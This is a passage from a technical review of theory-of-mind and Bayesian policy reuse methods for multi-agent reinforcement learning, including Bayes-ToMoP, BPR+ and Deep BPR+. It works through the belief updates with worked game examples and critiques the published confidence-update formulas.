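The opponent's behaviour when its model fails provides a better explanation. In *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, an earlier paper on Limited Bidding, De Weerd and Verheij traced a typical match between third-order and second-order agents. Both begin with zero-order play and notice that their first-order predictions are right, so both move up to first-order play. Their second-order predictions then become accurate, and both move up to second-order play. Now none of the second-order agent's predictions are right, so it loses confidence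 in all of them and returns to zero-order play. The third-order agent tries to exploit this with first-order play, but the opponent can recognise that and moves up again, so the third-order agent has to keep adjusting to its changes.

Higher orders also use more memory, and an agent might do better to use that memory for something else. Limited Bidding has 226 situations with a real choice, and a second-order agent needs three distributions for each. De Weerd and Verheij built a zero-order rival with a comparable amount of memory, which it used to condition its forecast on its own last bid in the same situation. The second-order agent still won by 0.2 rounds per game on average, although 50 games may have been too few for the rival to fill its larger memory. In the 2013 rock-paper-scissors experiments, however, remembering more of the opponent's past behaviour seemed to help more than attributing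 beliefs to it.

These results are weak evidence of how the agents would fare against other kinds of program. Each simulated agent has the same value function and way of learning as its opponent, so its model of the opponent is unusually accurate. De Weerd and colleagues leave a direct comparison with classical strategies to future work. They also point out that their agents are easy to predict because they always take the action with the highest value, and that a lower-order agent could protect itself by choosing less rigidly.

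### Ties, learning speeds and payoffs

Lizard-Spock shows how much the method depends on a unique best response. Scissors and lizard both beat paper. If a zero-order opponent has a learning speed of 1 and has just seen the agent play paper, it is certain the agent will play paper again and chooses between scissors and lizard with equal probability. An agent with a lower learning speed assumes that its opponent also gives older moves a little weight, which would normally break the tie, so it predicts a single action and is wrong half the time. In the earlier version of the model, where agents always randomise, a first-order agent's best possible score against a zero-order opponent fell from 0.9 in rock-paper-scissors to 0.3 in lizard-Spock.

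Learning speeds matter in this game even when the opponent doesn't toss a coin. Suppose the agent has played lizard for a long time, then Spock once, then paper once. An opponent with a learning speed of 0.5 would answer with lizard, which beats both recent moves. An opponent with a learning speed of 0.2 would still give lizard most of the weight and answer with scissors. A first-order agent assumes its opponent learns at the same speed it does, so an agent with a speed of 0.5 will predict lizard from both opponents and be wrong about the slower one.

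The assumption of equal learning speeds matters little in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where scores are no higher when the two speeds match. This makes sense at least for fast learners, since any two opponents with learning speeds above two thirds respond identically to the agent's last move. In lizard-Spock and Limited Bidding, first-order agents do best when the speeds are equal, though they usually win even when the speeds differ. *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, later applied the model to a game with up to 24 actions, and its agents still make the same assumption.

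Unknown payoffs may be a more serious problem. In *The Minds of Many*, von der Osten, Kirley and Miller extended the equations to several opponents, so that an agent also estimates what its rivals expect from each other. They tested the agents in a game where five players share a resource, such as a stock of fish. Zero-order and first-order agents got identical results when they knew the payoffs, but zero-order agents did better when they had to learn the payoffs through Q-learning. One likely reason is that errors in a first-order agent's payoff estimates affect both its predictions of the others' choices and its own choice.

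### From actions to policy labels

The same equations also work with beliefs about whole policies. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the actions with two labels, cooperative and uncooperative. The zero-order belief is about the other player's label, and the first-order belief is about the agent's own. The agents also use their beliefs for a different purpose, to avoid disappointing their partner.

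Their test case is the Stag Hunt, a non-zero-sum game. In one version, two players who hunt a stag together earn 40 each, and two who trap hares earn 20 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player earns nothing and the other earns 30. Both hunting stag and both trapping hares are Nash equilibria, and self-interested learners can easily get stuck trapping hares.

After each episode, the agent uses its two beliefs to calculate $\phi$, the reward it thinks the other player expected. If the other player received less, the agent subtracts the shortfall, multiplied by a guilt sensitivity $\theta$, from its own reward. Suppose both beliefs give cooperation a probability of 0.8. Then $\phi = 0.64 \times 40 + 0.16 \times 0 + 0.16 \times 30 + 0.04 \times 20 = 31.2$. If both players trap hares, the other player's shortfall is 11.2. With $\theta = 3$, the agent's reward drops from 20 to −13.6. If the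 agent hunts stag while the other player traps hares, the agent earns nothing, but the shortfall is only 1.2, so the agent ends up with −3.6. Hunting stag is therefore the better response even to a partner that traps hares, which leaves only the cooperative equilibrium.

This works only if $\phi$ is above 20. An agent that thinks its partner expects no more than the hare payoff feels no guilt about trapping hares, however sensitive it is to guilt. The method therefore depends on the first-order belief, which Nguyen and colleagues tested by comparing their agents with guilt-averse agents whose first-order beliefs never changed. The agents with changing beliefs cooperated more after 500 steps of the simple game, especially when both players were initially unlikely to cooperate. On a four-by-four grid with a moving stag, they also learned to cooperate faster when they started near the hares,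 but had no clear advantage when they started near the stag.

Nguyen and colleagues say that they built their agents as in the 2013 model, but their updates differ from it in two ways. First, de Weerd and colleagues' agents use the integrated belief only to choose an action, and they update their zero-order belief from what the opponent did. In Nguyen and colleagues' agents, the integrated belief replaces the zero-order belief, which therefore moves towards the label that the agent predicted. The observed label affects this update only through the confidence. Second, the first-order belief changes at a rate set by the confidence instead of the learning speed. If the predictions keep failing, the confidence falls towards zero and both beliefs stop changing, even if the other player always behaves the same way.

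The agents also have an easier task than most players of a competitive game, because they learn the correct label for the other player's policy at the end of every episode. Bayes-ToMoP applies the same integration rule to policies, but its agents must infer which policy they are facing.

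## Zero-order beliefs about policies: Bayesian policy reuse

Bayes-ToMoP forms its zero-order belief with Bayesian policy reuse, or BPR. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy designed BPR in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) for a single agent that faces an unfamiliar task and has too few attempts to learn a new policy. For each attempt, the agent picks one of the policies it already has, trying to lose as little as possible compared with using the best of them every time.

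In the simplest example, a robot golfer has four clubs and three shots at a hole 179 yards away. It can't measure the distance to the hole and detects only roughly how far from the hole each ball lands. It has practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, so it has data on how often each club overshoots or undershoots each of them. The first shot, with the longest club, lands 20 to 50 yards too far. This result best fits the 170-yard practice hole, so the robot switches to the best club for 170 yards, which is also the best for 179.

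*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to repeated games by treating each opponent policy as a task. This version is called BPR+. Bayes-ToMoP without its first-order belief is equivalent to BPR+.

### Performance models and the choice of policy

In BPR, the agent's library $\Pi$ usually contains a best response to each policy in the opponent's library $\mathcal{J}$. Before the contest, the agent plays each of its policies many times against each opponent policy and fits a distribution to the returns $U$. These distributions are the performance models $P(U \mid j, \pi)$. With six policies on each side, the agent needs 36 of them.

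If the agent plays $\pi_t$ in episode $t$ and earns $u_t$, it updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

$$\beta^{(0)}_t(j) = \frac{P(u_t \mid j, \pi_t)\,\beta^{(0)}_{t-1}(j)}{\sum_{j' \in \mathcal{J}} P(u_t \mid j', \pi_t)\,\beta^{(0)}_{t-1}(j')}$$

The agent could then choose the policy with the highest expected return, but this policy may reveal little about the opponent. Rosman and colleagues tried several rules that also encourage exploration. The most successful, which they call expected improvement, starts from the highest expected return and looks for the policy most likely to beat it:

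$$\bar U = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{j} \beta^{(0)}(j)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid j, \pi], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{j} \beta^{(0)}(j) \int_{\bar U}^{U^{\max}} P(U^+ \mid j, \pi)\, dU^+$$

The integral is the probability that $\pi$ earns more than $\bar U$ against $j$. The name is slightly misleading because the rule ignores the size of the improvement. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 6 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The rule picks the second, since the first can never earn more than 5. BPR+ uses Gaussian performance models, which avoid this problem once the agent is sure of its opponent. The best response then earns more than its own average half the time, and any policy with a lower average exceeds that same value less often.

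Rosman and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a base station sends a drone to one of 68 locations to look for poachers. Expected improvement settled on an answer fastest. Three other rules took about 15 episodes, and one that chose at random 30% of the time had not settled after 50. BPR also learned faster than a standard bandit algorithm. After every episode, a BPR agent revises its expectations for all 68 policies, whereas the bandit algorithm learns only about the policy it has just tried.

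### A three-policy example

Suppose a soccer opponent attacks through the left, the centre or the right, and the agent has a defence for each. The return is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the performance models give the agent these chances of winning:

| Agent's policy | Left attack | Central attack | Right attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Guard centre | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
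| Guard right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent starts by considering the three attacks equally likely. Guarding the left has the highest average chance of winning, 57%, so it does that and loses. The probability of this loss was 0.1 against the left attack and 0.6 against each of the others. The new belief in the left attack is therefore $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6)$, or about 0.08, and the other two attacks share the rest equally. If the opponent is really attacking through the centre, the next episodes might go like this:

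| Episode | Agent's policy | Result | Belief in left | Belief in centre | Belief in right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard left | loss | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Guard right | loss | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Guard centre | win | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In this example, expected improvement always picks the policy with the highest expected return, because only a win can beat an average between 0 and 1.

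### Opponents that produce the same returns

The first episode left the central and right attacks tied because the agent's policy did equally well against both. Repeating that policy would never have separated them, so the agent had to try a different one.

An agent loses little by mistaking one task for another if each policy in the library performs almost equally well on both, so Rosman and colleagues deliberately group such tasks into one type. The mistake is harmful when two opponents look alike under the agent's current policy but call for different responses.

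Hernandez-Leal and colleagues found both kinds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not a zero-sum game. Two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other earns nothing. One opponent strategy, Bully, always defects, so the best response is to defect. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, so the best response is to cooperate. Pavlov cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice. BPR+ sometimes mistook Pavlov for tit-for-tat, since both keep cooperating with a cooperative agent, but it still earned the maximum.

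A switch from Bully to tit-for-tat loses the agent more reward. The agent has been defecting, so tit-for-tat defects too, and the agent keeps earning 1 a round when it could earn 3. BPR+ therefore keeps experimenting after it has identified its opponent, and experiments more when its recent rewards are low. In games of 100 rounds with a switch from Bully to tit-for-tat halfway through, it averaged 1.67 a round, against 0.99 without these experiments and 2.0 for an agent that always knew the opponent's strategy. Against other switching opponents, the experiments lowered the average only slightly. For example, it fell from 1.95 to 1.90 when the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully.

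In coordination games, many of a partner's possible policies can seem equally likely. In *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues consider two players who earn nothing unless their policies match. Each failure rules out one of the partner's possible policies but doesn't help the agent choose among the rest, so the agent may have to try them all. If the partner changes policy during the search, the agent may already have ruled out the new one.

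### Beliefs that reach zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by a likelihood, so a candidate policy whose probability reaches zero stays at zero. Its probability reaches zero as soon as the agent receives a return that the candidate could not have produced. This is harmless if the opponent's policy is fixed and the performance models are right, but an opponent that switches policies may later adopt one the agent has ruled out.

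Very small beliefs are almost as slow to recover, as in the earlier example of the rock-lover. Suppose the soccer agent starts with equal beliefs in the central and right attacks, then guards the centre for 50 episodes, winning 40 and losing 10. It would have to lose 22 times in a row with the same defence before it considered the two attacks equally likely again.

BPR+ solves this by adding a small constant to the beliefs so that none can drop to zero. If the minimum is 0.01, the soccer agent starts guarding the right after only four straight losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, BPR+ detected a switch from tit-for-tat to Bully within three rounds, while an earlier method that also knew the opponent's possible strategies took more than 30.

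A minimum belief treats a switch as equally plausible at any time. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, instead move the belief back towards its starting point $P_0$ as a switch becomes more likely. If $q_n$ is the probability of a switch after $n$ games against the same opponent, the update between games is

$$\beta^{(0)}(j) \leftarrow (1 - q_n)\,\beta^{(0)}(j) + q_n\,P_0(j)$$

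Their printed formula swaps the two weights, but their explanation matches this version. The update is exact if the opponent changes policy at random times and draws its next policy from $P_0$. In their experiments, the opponent changed policy every ten games, and the agent expected a change after about ten. Neither method models why an opponent switches, so neither can predict a switch made in response to the agent's play.

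### Opponents outside the library

The beliefs always add up to one, even when none of the candidates is correct. Suppose the soccer opponent has a fourth attack that beats all three defences. If the agent chooses its policies as before and loses the first four episodes, its beliefs in the left, central and right attacks are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. It calculates a 57% chance of winning the next episode by guarding the right. As it keeps losing, its belief will move from one wrong candidate to another.

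A near match can still be useful. The golfer had never practised at 179 yards, but the 170-yard hole led it to the right club. To recognise when no candidate is close enough, BPR+ calculates how probable each recent reward was under each candidate. If the average over the last $n$ rounds is below a threshold $\rho$ for every candidate, the agent concludes that the opponent is new:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} P(r_i \mid j, \pi_i) < \rho \quad \text{for all } j \in \mathcal{J}$$

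Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose $n = 7$ and $\rho = 0.8$ by experiment. These values would not suit a game with noisier results. An agent that correctly guards the centre in the soccer example wins 80% of the time, so the average probability of its results is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the agent would often mistake a familiar opponent for a new one.

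When BPR+ detects a new opponent, it plays exploratory moves to learn the opponent's policy and then calculates a best response. It adds both policies to its libraries and fills in the missing performance models by simulation. In one test, the opponent switched at round 100 to Bully, which was not in the library, and the agent had learned a response by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, the agent needed only about three rounds to recognise it. The method assumes that the opponent will not switch again while the agent is learning.

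The learning phase takes much longer in complex games. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, Deep BPR+, combines the agent's existing responses in one neural network with shared lower layers, and uses those layers as a starting point for each new response. It learned new responses faster this way than from scratch. *Exp3.P-based Autonomous Decision Algorithm against Non-stationary Opponents with Partially Known Policies* (2025) also deals with incomplete libraries and aims to guarantee a limit on the agent's regret.

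### Evidence from observed play

An agent that waits for the return learns one number per episode and can't correct a mistake until the episode ends. Rosman and colleagues had already allowed for more detailed evidence than the return. They simulated a telephone service that had to work out which of 20 language models suited a caller. The agent did best with the full sequence of states, less well with individual rewards, and worst with the total return, although it eventually made the right choice with all three. However, an agent needs far more data to model detailed evidence.

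*Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang et al., 2022) reduces the amount of data needed by fitting a function to each known task that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The likelihood of a task is the product of the probabilities its function assigns to the observed steps. The agent can evaluate steps it has never seen, and needs only one more function to recognise a new task. The same approach could identify opponents, because an opponent's policy affects which state comes next.

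*Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) introduces Bayes-Pepper, which uses both returns and observed play. The agent starts each game with a belief based on previous returns. During the game, it gives increasing weight to a second belief based on observed states and actions, and it can change policy before the game ends. The paper tests Bayes-Pepper in a grid game where some opponents block the route to a large reward and others leave it open. With a new opponent every five to ten games, Bayes-Pepper averaged 5.44 per game, compared with 3.02 for a fixed policy trained against both types and 8.48 for an agent that knew each opponent's type. Bayes-Pepper needs prior training against every opponent type, with the types labelled.

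Deep BPR+ trains a neural network to imitate the opponent's observed play and measures how far this model diverges from a stored model of each candidate. It then multiplies the usual Bayesian update by a factor inversely proportional to the divergence. Suppose that after the first loss in the soccer example, the model of the observed play diverges by 0.1 from the central attack and by 0.4 from each of the other two. The central attack's factor is four times the others', so the agent's belief in it rises from 0.46 to 0.77. The agent would guard the centre next, instead of first guarding the right for an episode.

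In two cooperative grid games and a competitive soccer game, Deep BPR+ identified policies more accurately than BPR+, especially when the policies changed often. But its way of combining the evidence is less principled than Bayes' rule. Zheng and colleagues treat the return and the observed play as independent, although both come from the same episode, so the agent may count some evidence twice.

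Later algorithms focus on opponents that switch policies faster. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently tracking multi-strategic opponents*, proposed context-aware Bayesian policy reuse for opponents that may change policy within an episode. The agent combines a belief carried over between episodes with one it updates during play using opponent models. Lee, Huang and colleagues, in *BSI-PT*, also combine inference between episodes with tracking during them, and report more accurate predictions than other versions of BPR.

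This is harder when the agent can't see everything the opponent does. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* (2022) introduced Bayes-Lab, which trains a neural network for each known opponent policy to reconstruct the opponent's actions from the agent's own observations and actions. If the agent can see the opponent's real actions, it compares them with the reconstructed ones. Otherwise, it replays the episode with the reconstructed actions and checks whether they produce the same observations. The replay requires a simulator and a known starting position.

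The test was a predator-prey game in which the agent was the prey and three predators switched every ten episodes between four fixed ways of chasing it. With one of the prey's policies, clockwise and anticlockwise pursuit gave almost identical returns, but the reconstructions differed more clearly. Bayes-Lab identified the predators' policy about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Deep BPR+ and 65% for BPR+. Deep BPR+ was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on full information about the opponent, but here it could use only information from the prey's limited field of view. The predators also never used a policy from outside the library.

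### Learned embeddings and inferred intentions

Other researchers replace the list of candidates with an embedding, a short list of numbers that a trained neural network produces to summarise observed play. The agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, which lets the agent respond to opponents that fall between known types. But the embedding does not identify which stored policy to use, so the agent has to learn how to respond to it.

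The networks differ mainly in what their embeddings have to predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to ToMnet, a 2018 system that uses one embedding for another agent's long-term character and another for its current state of mind. Most later systems predict the opponent's next action. LIAM also predicts what the opponent observes, and OMG predicts future states of the game.

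Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the best thing to predict depends on the game, since the opponent's next action matters in rock-paper-scissors, while a chess player also needs to think about future positions. Their system, MIX, learns how to weight embeddings that predict the opponent's actions and observations, future states, and the agent's own future rewards. It matched or beat earlier methods in games including a simple form of poker and simulated football.

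Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, return to a library of responses, this time for working with unfamiliar teammates. They train pairs of agents and then swap partners to see which pairs play alike. If $J(A,B)$ is the score when the first player from pair $A$ joins the second from pair $B$, the similarity of the pairs is

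$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A,B) + J(B,A)}{J(A,A) + J(B,B)}$$

Two pairs that score 100 with their own partners and 40 after a swap have a similarity of 0.4. The method groups similar partners and trains a best response to each group. During play, another network estimates a new teammate's intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked, and the agent uses the response for the group that fits best. In a simple signalling game, this worked about as well as a single policy trained with all the partners when there were few partners, and better when there were many.

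Ni and colleagues call this theory of mind, but an intention to pick up an onion is not a belief about what the agent will do. None of the four things MIX predicts is such a belief either. ToMnet comes closer because it can infer that another agent has a false belief, but that belief is about the other agent's surroundings, such as where an object is. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* does list opponents' beliefs among the signals researchers have used to train embeddings.

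An embedding might also capture an opponent's expectations without being trained on them directly. For instance, a network must track the agent's past actions to predict a fictitious player's next move. MIX's training does little to encourage this because its opponents have fixed policies. Even if an embedding did contain this information, the agent could not read it as a probability for each of its own policies, which it would need to calculate the opponent's best response.

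## First-order beliefs about policies: the Bayes-ToMoP algorithm

Bayes-ToMoP, short for Bayesian Theory of Mind on Policy, stores the probability that the opponent might assign to each of the agent's own policies, a belief that embeddings leave out. Yang and colleagues describe two versions. Bayes-ToMoP-0 has only a zero-order belief and is equivalent to BPR+. Its choices follow from its starting belief, performance models and past returns, so a rival that has all three can calculate which policy it will play next. Bayes-ToMoP-1, which makes this calculation, adds a first-order belief and a confidence, as in the model of de Weerd and colleagues, but its beliefs are about policies.

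Yang and colleagues give three reasons for not using the action-level model as it stands. It predicts single actions, so it adapts slowly when the opponent changes its whole policy. It does poorly against strategies it has not seen before. And they say it works only when the agent reasons exactly one order deeper than its opponent. This last criticism is too strong, because de Weerd and colleagues got similar results with wider gaps, and their agents can lose confidence in deeper predictions and fall back on shallower ones.

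### One episode, step by step

At the start of each episode, Bayes-ToMoP-1 predicts which policy the opponent will use. It assumes that the opponent holds the belief $\beta^{(1)}$ and chooses by expected improvement, as a BPR agent would. If $P_{\text{opp}}(U \mid \pi, j)$ is the distribution of the opponent's returns when it plays $j$ against $\pi$, the first-order prediction is

$$\hat\jmath = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \beta^{(1)}(\pi) \int_{\bar U}^{U^{\max}} P_{\text{opp}}(U^+ \mid \pi, j)\, dU^+$$

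Here $\bar U$ is the highest return the opponent could expect under that belief. The agent then uses de Weerd and colleagues' integration rule to mix the prediction into its zero-order belief, weighting the prediction by its confidence $c_1$.

The agent applies expected improvement again, this time with the integrated belief and its own performance models $P_{\text{self}}(U \mid j, \pi)$, to choose a policy $\pi$. It plays $\pi$ for the whole episode and records its own return $r_{\text{self}}$ and the opponent's return $r_{\text{opp}}$. It updates its zero-order belief from $r_{\text{self}}$, as in BPR, and its first-order belief from $r_{\text{opp}}$:

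$$\beta^{(1)}(\pi') \propto P_{\text{opp}}(r_{\text{opp}} \mid \pi', \hat\jmath)\,\beta^{(1)}(\pi')$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent divides the results by their total, so that the belief still adds up to one.

This first-order update simulates the opponent's use of Bayes' rule. The opponent knows its own policy and compares how well each of the agent's policies explains the return. The agent can't see which policy the opponent used, so it runs the simulation with its prediction $\hat\jmath$ instead.

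Finally, the agent adjusts its confidence and checks whether the opponent seems to be using a policy from outside the library. The integrated belief affects only the choice of policy, and the agent discards it afterwards. A wrong prediction can therefore make the agent lose an episode, but it doesn't distort the zero-order belief.

### Two episodes of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose each player has three policies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. Without noise, one episode would reveal the opponent's policy, so suppose the expected result occurs with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. Scissors against paper, for example, wins 80% of the time, ties 10% and loses 10%. The opponent is a Bayes-ToMoP-0 agent, and its starting belief happens to match the agent's first-order belief.

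Under expected improvement, each player in this game chooses the policy most likely to win, which is whichever one beats the rival's most probable policy. This is because the highest expected return is always between 0 and 1, and only a win can exceed it.

The agent starts with a zero-order belief of 0.4 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.3 for scissors. Its first-order belief is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same moves, and its confidence is 0.3. An opponent that expects rock will play paper, so the first-order prediction is paper. The integrated belief in paper is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51$. Paper is now the most probable policy, so the agent plays scissors. The opponent plays paper, and the agent wins.

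A win with scissors had a probability of 0.8 against paper and 0.1 against either rock or scissors. Multiplying the zero-order belief by these likelihoods gives 0.04, 0.24 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.31, gives a new zero-order belief of about 0.13, 0.77 and 0.10.

For the first-order update, the agent considers what an opponent that lost with paper would conclude. Paper loses to scissors with probability 0.8 and to rock or paper with probability 0.1 each. Multiplying these probabilities by the previous first-order belief gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.16, which normalize to a new belief of about 0.21, 0.13 and 0.67. The agent knows it played scissors, but the opponent has seen only a loss and can't be sure.

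The confidence also changes. Under the simplest rule in *Bayes-ToMoP* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2018), it moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards 1 after a win and towards 0 after a loss or a tie. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the confidence rises from 0.3 to $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.79$.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order belief (rock, paper, scissors) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.13, 0.77, 0.10 |
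| First-order belief (rock, paper, scissors) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.67 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| First-order prediction | paper | rock |
| Integrated belief (rock, paper, scissors) | 0.28, 0.51, 0.21 | 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 |
| Opponent plays | paper | rock |
| Agent plays | scissors | paper |
| Result | win | win |
| Result with the zero-order belief alone | tie | loss |

In the second episode, the two beliefs lead to different policies. Under the zero-order belief, the opponent is most likely to play paper again because it has just played it, so an agent using only this belief would repeat scissors and lose to rock. Under the first-order belief, the opponent expects scissors after losing with paper, so it will switch to rock. The agent needs a confidence of at least 0.39 to act on this prediction, so its original 0.3 would not have been enough.

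In the third episode, the agent predicts scissors and plays rock, while its zero-order belief favours rock, which the opponent has just abandoned. The zero-order update assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed, so its estimate tends to lag behind an opponent that changes its policy after every loss.

### When the prediction is wrong

The agent simulated the opponent exactly in this example because both predictions were right. Now suppose the opponent starts with a belief of 0.3 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.4 for scissors, and everything else is the same. The opponent expects scissors and opens with rock. The agent still predicts paper and plays scissors, so it loses.

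The opponent has won with rock, which makes it 84% sure that the agent played scissors. But the agent simulates an opponent that won with paper. Paper usually wins only against rock, so the first-order belief in rock jumps to 0.89. The agent now thinks the opponent is nearly certain that the agent played rock, although the agent didn't play rock and the opponent considers rock unlikely.

| Episode | First-order prediction | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Result | Opponent's real belief afterwards | First-order belief afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
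|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | rock | scissors | loss | 0.08, 0.08, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 2 | paper | rock | paper | win | 0.05, 0.41, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.05, 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | paper | rock | scissors | loss | 0.01, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.22 |

The loss in the first episode lowers the agent's confidence in its first-order prediction so far that in the second episode it relies on its zero-order belief. That belief correctly favours rock, so the agent plays paper and wins. But the simple rule raises confidence after any win, even one the agent got by ignoring its first-order prediction. In the third episode, the agent therefore relies on the same wrong prediction again and loses, although its zero-order belief in rock has reached 98%.

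Later evidence doesn't automatically correct the first-order belief. After one wrong prediction, the agent's odds of rock against scissors have risen eightfold and the opponent's have fallen eightfold, a 64-fold difference. If the agent predicts correctly from then on, both multiply their beliefs by the same likelihoods, so the difference remains. Action-level agents avoid this problem because they update the first-order belief from their own visible actions, and exponential smoothing gradually erases any initial error.

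Bayes-ToMoP simulates the opponent's update using its original prediction, even when the return makes that prediction implausible. The agent could reduce the damage with information it already has. After the first loss, its updated zero-order belief puts 84% on rock. If it simulated an opponent that had won with rock instead of paper, its first-order belief would move to 0.21, 0.13 and 0.67, and it would correctly predict rock in the next episode. Better still, it could simulate the update for each policy the opponent might have used and weight the results by each policy's probability.

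### The win-rate rule

The simple rule for confidence also fails against stationary opponents. Suppose the agent is certain that its opponent always plays rock, but its first-order predictions are always wrong. When its confidence is low, it plays paper and wins, which raises the confidence above one half. It then follows the first-order prediction and fails, which lowers the confidence again. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the confidence soon alternates between 0.23 and 0.77, and the agent wins only every other episode, even though it has already identified its opponent. Yang and colleagues noticed this oscillation and replaced the rule with a more elaborate one.

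The new rule depends on the agent's win rate $v_i$ after episode $i$. *Bayes-ToMoP* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2019), a short conference summary of the work, defines this as the win rate over the most recent $l$ episodes. But the formula averages the agent's rewards, which equals the win rate only if a win counts as 1 and every other result counts as 0. If a loss counts as −1 instead and there are no ties, an average of 0.7 means the agent wins 85% of its episodes.

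$$c_1 \leftarrow \begin{cases} \big((1-\lambda)\,c_1 + \lambda\big)\,F & \text{if } v_i \ge v_{i-1} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\log v_i}{\log (v_i - \delta)}\,c_1\,F & \text{if } \delta < v_i < v_{i-1} \\[8pt] \lambda F & \text{if } v_i \le \delta \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable win rate, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.7. $F$ is a switch that flips between 1 and 0 whenever the win rate is at or below the threshold. While $F$ is 1, the confidence rises as long as the win rate holds steady or improves. While $F$ is 0, the confidence is zero and the agent plays like Bayes-ToMoP-0. $F$ presumably starts at 1, since the agent initially assumes it faces a Bayes-ToMoP-0 opponent.

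The middle line covers a win rate that has fallen but is still above the threshold. It looks like a gradual reduction, but with a threshold of 0.7 it removes almost all of the confidence:

| Win rate after the fall | Share of confidence that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 6.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.7% |
| 0.78 | 9.8% |
| 0.71 | 7.4% |

The share never exceeds 9.9%, so any fall in the win rate cuts the confidence by more than nine tenths. For a given new win rate, the size of the fall makes no difference, because the previous win rate only determines which line of the formula applies. Oddly, the cut is most severe when the agent is doing best. A fall from 100% to 99% leaves less than a tenth of the confidence that a fall from 100% to 78% would. A lower threshold makes the cut smaller. With $\delta = 0.3$, a fall to 80% would leave 32% of the confidence.

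Confidence also returns quickly, because the first line brings it back to at least 0.7 if $F$ is 1 and the win rate doesn't fall again in the next episode. With these settings, confidence is therefore always either at least 0.7 or below 0.1 after the first update, so the rule in effect switches the agent between first-order and zero-order play.

Yang and colleagues explain that the agent stops using its first-order belief when the win rate is at or below the threshold, but the formula for the switch $F$ does this only if $F$ was 1 beforehand. If $F$ was 0, it changes to 1 and the confidence jumps to 0.7. Switching in both directions makes sense as a way to try the other kind of play whenever the current one is failing, but it matters when the switch happens.

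Suppose the win rate covers ten episodes, and the agent has won all ten by following its first-order predictions. The opponent then switches to a stationary policy. Against this policy, the first-order predictions always fail and the zero-order belief always succeeds. The first failure lowers the confidence to 0.07. The agent wins the next episode with its zero-order belief, which raises the confidence to 0.72, so it returns to its first-order predictions and fails again. After the third failure, the win rate falls to 0.7 and $F$ changes to 0.

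The agent now wins an episode with its zero-order belief. This win replaces an older win in the ten-episode window, so the win rate is still 0.7 and $F$ changes back to 1. From then on, $F$ changes after every episode. The agent wins every second episode, its win rate settles at 0.5, and the oscillation that the rule was meant to stop continues indefinitely.

The agent would avoid this problem if it waited until it had played a full window of episodes before applying the switching rule. The wins from zero-order play would then lift its win rate above the threshold, and $F$ would stay at 0. Yang and colleagues may have intended such a delay, because they describe $l$ as the number of episodes before the agent considers that its opponent has become less sophisticated. Their agent's high win rates against switching opponents also suggest that their program doesn't follow the printed formula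 literally.

### Confidence as a probability

The agent never calculates how probable its result would have been if the opponent were using zero-order theory of mind, or if it were not. Neither rule therefore justifies reading a confidence of 0.79 as a 79% chance that the opponent is reasoning that way.

Bayes' rule would give a true probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent is a ToM-0 agent whose belief is $\beta^{(1)}$, and let the alternative be an opponent with a fixed policy, for which the agent already has the belief $\beta^{(0)}$. After an episode with return $r$, the update is

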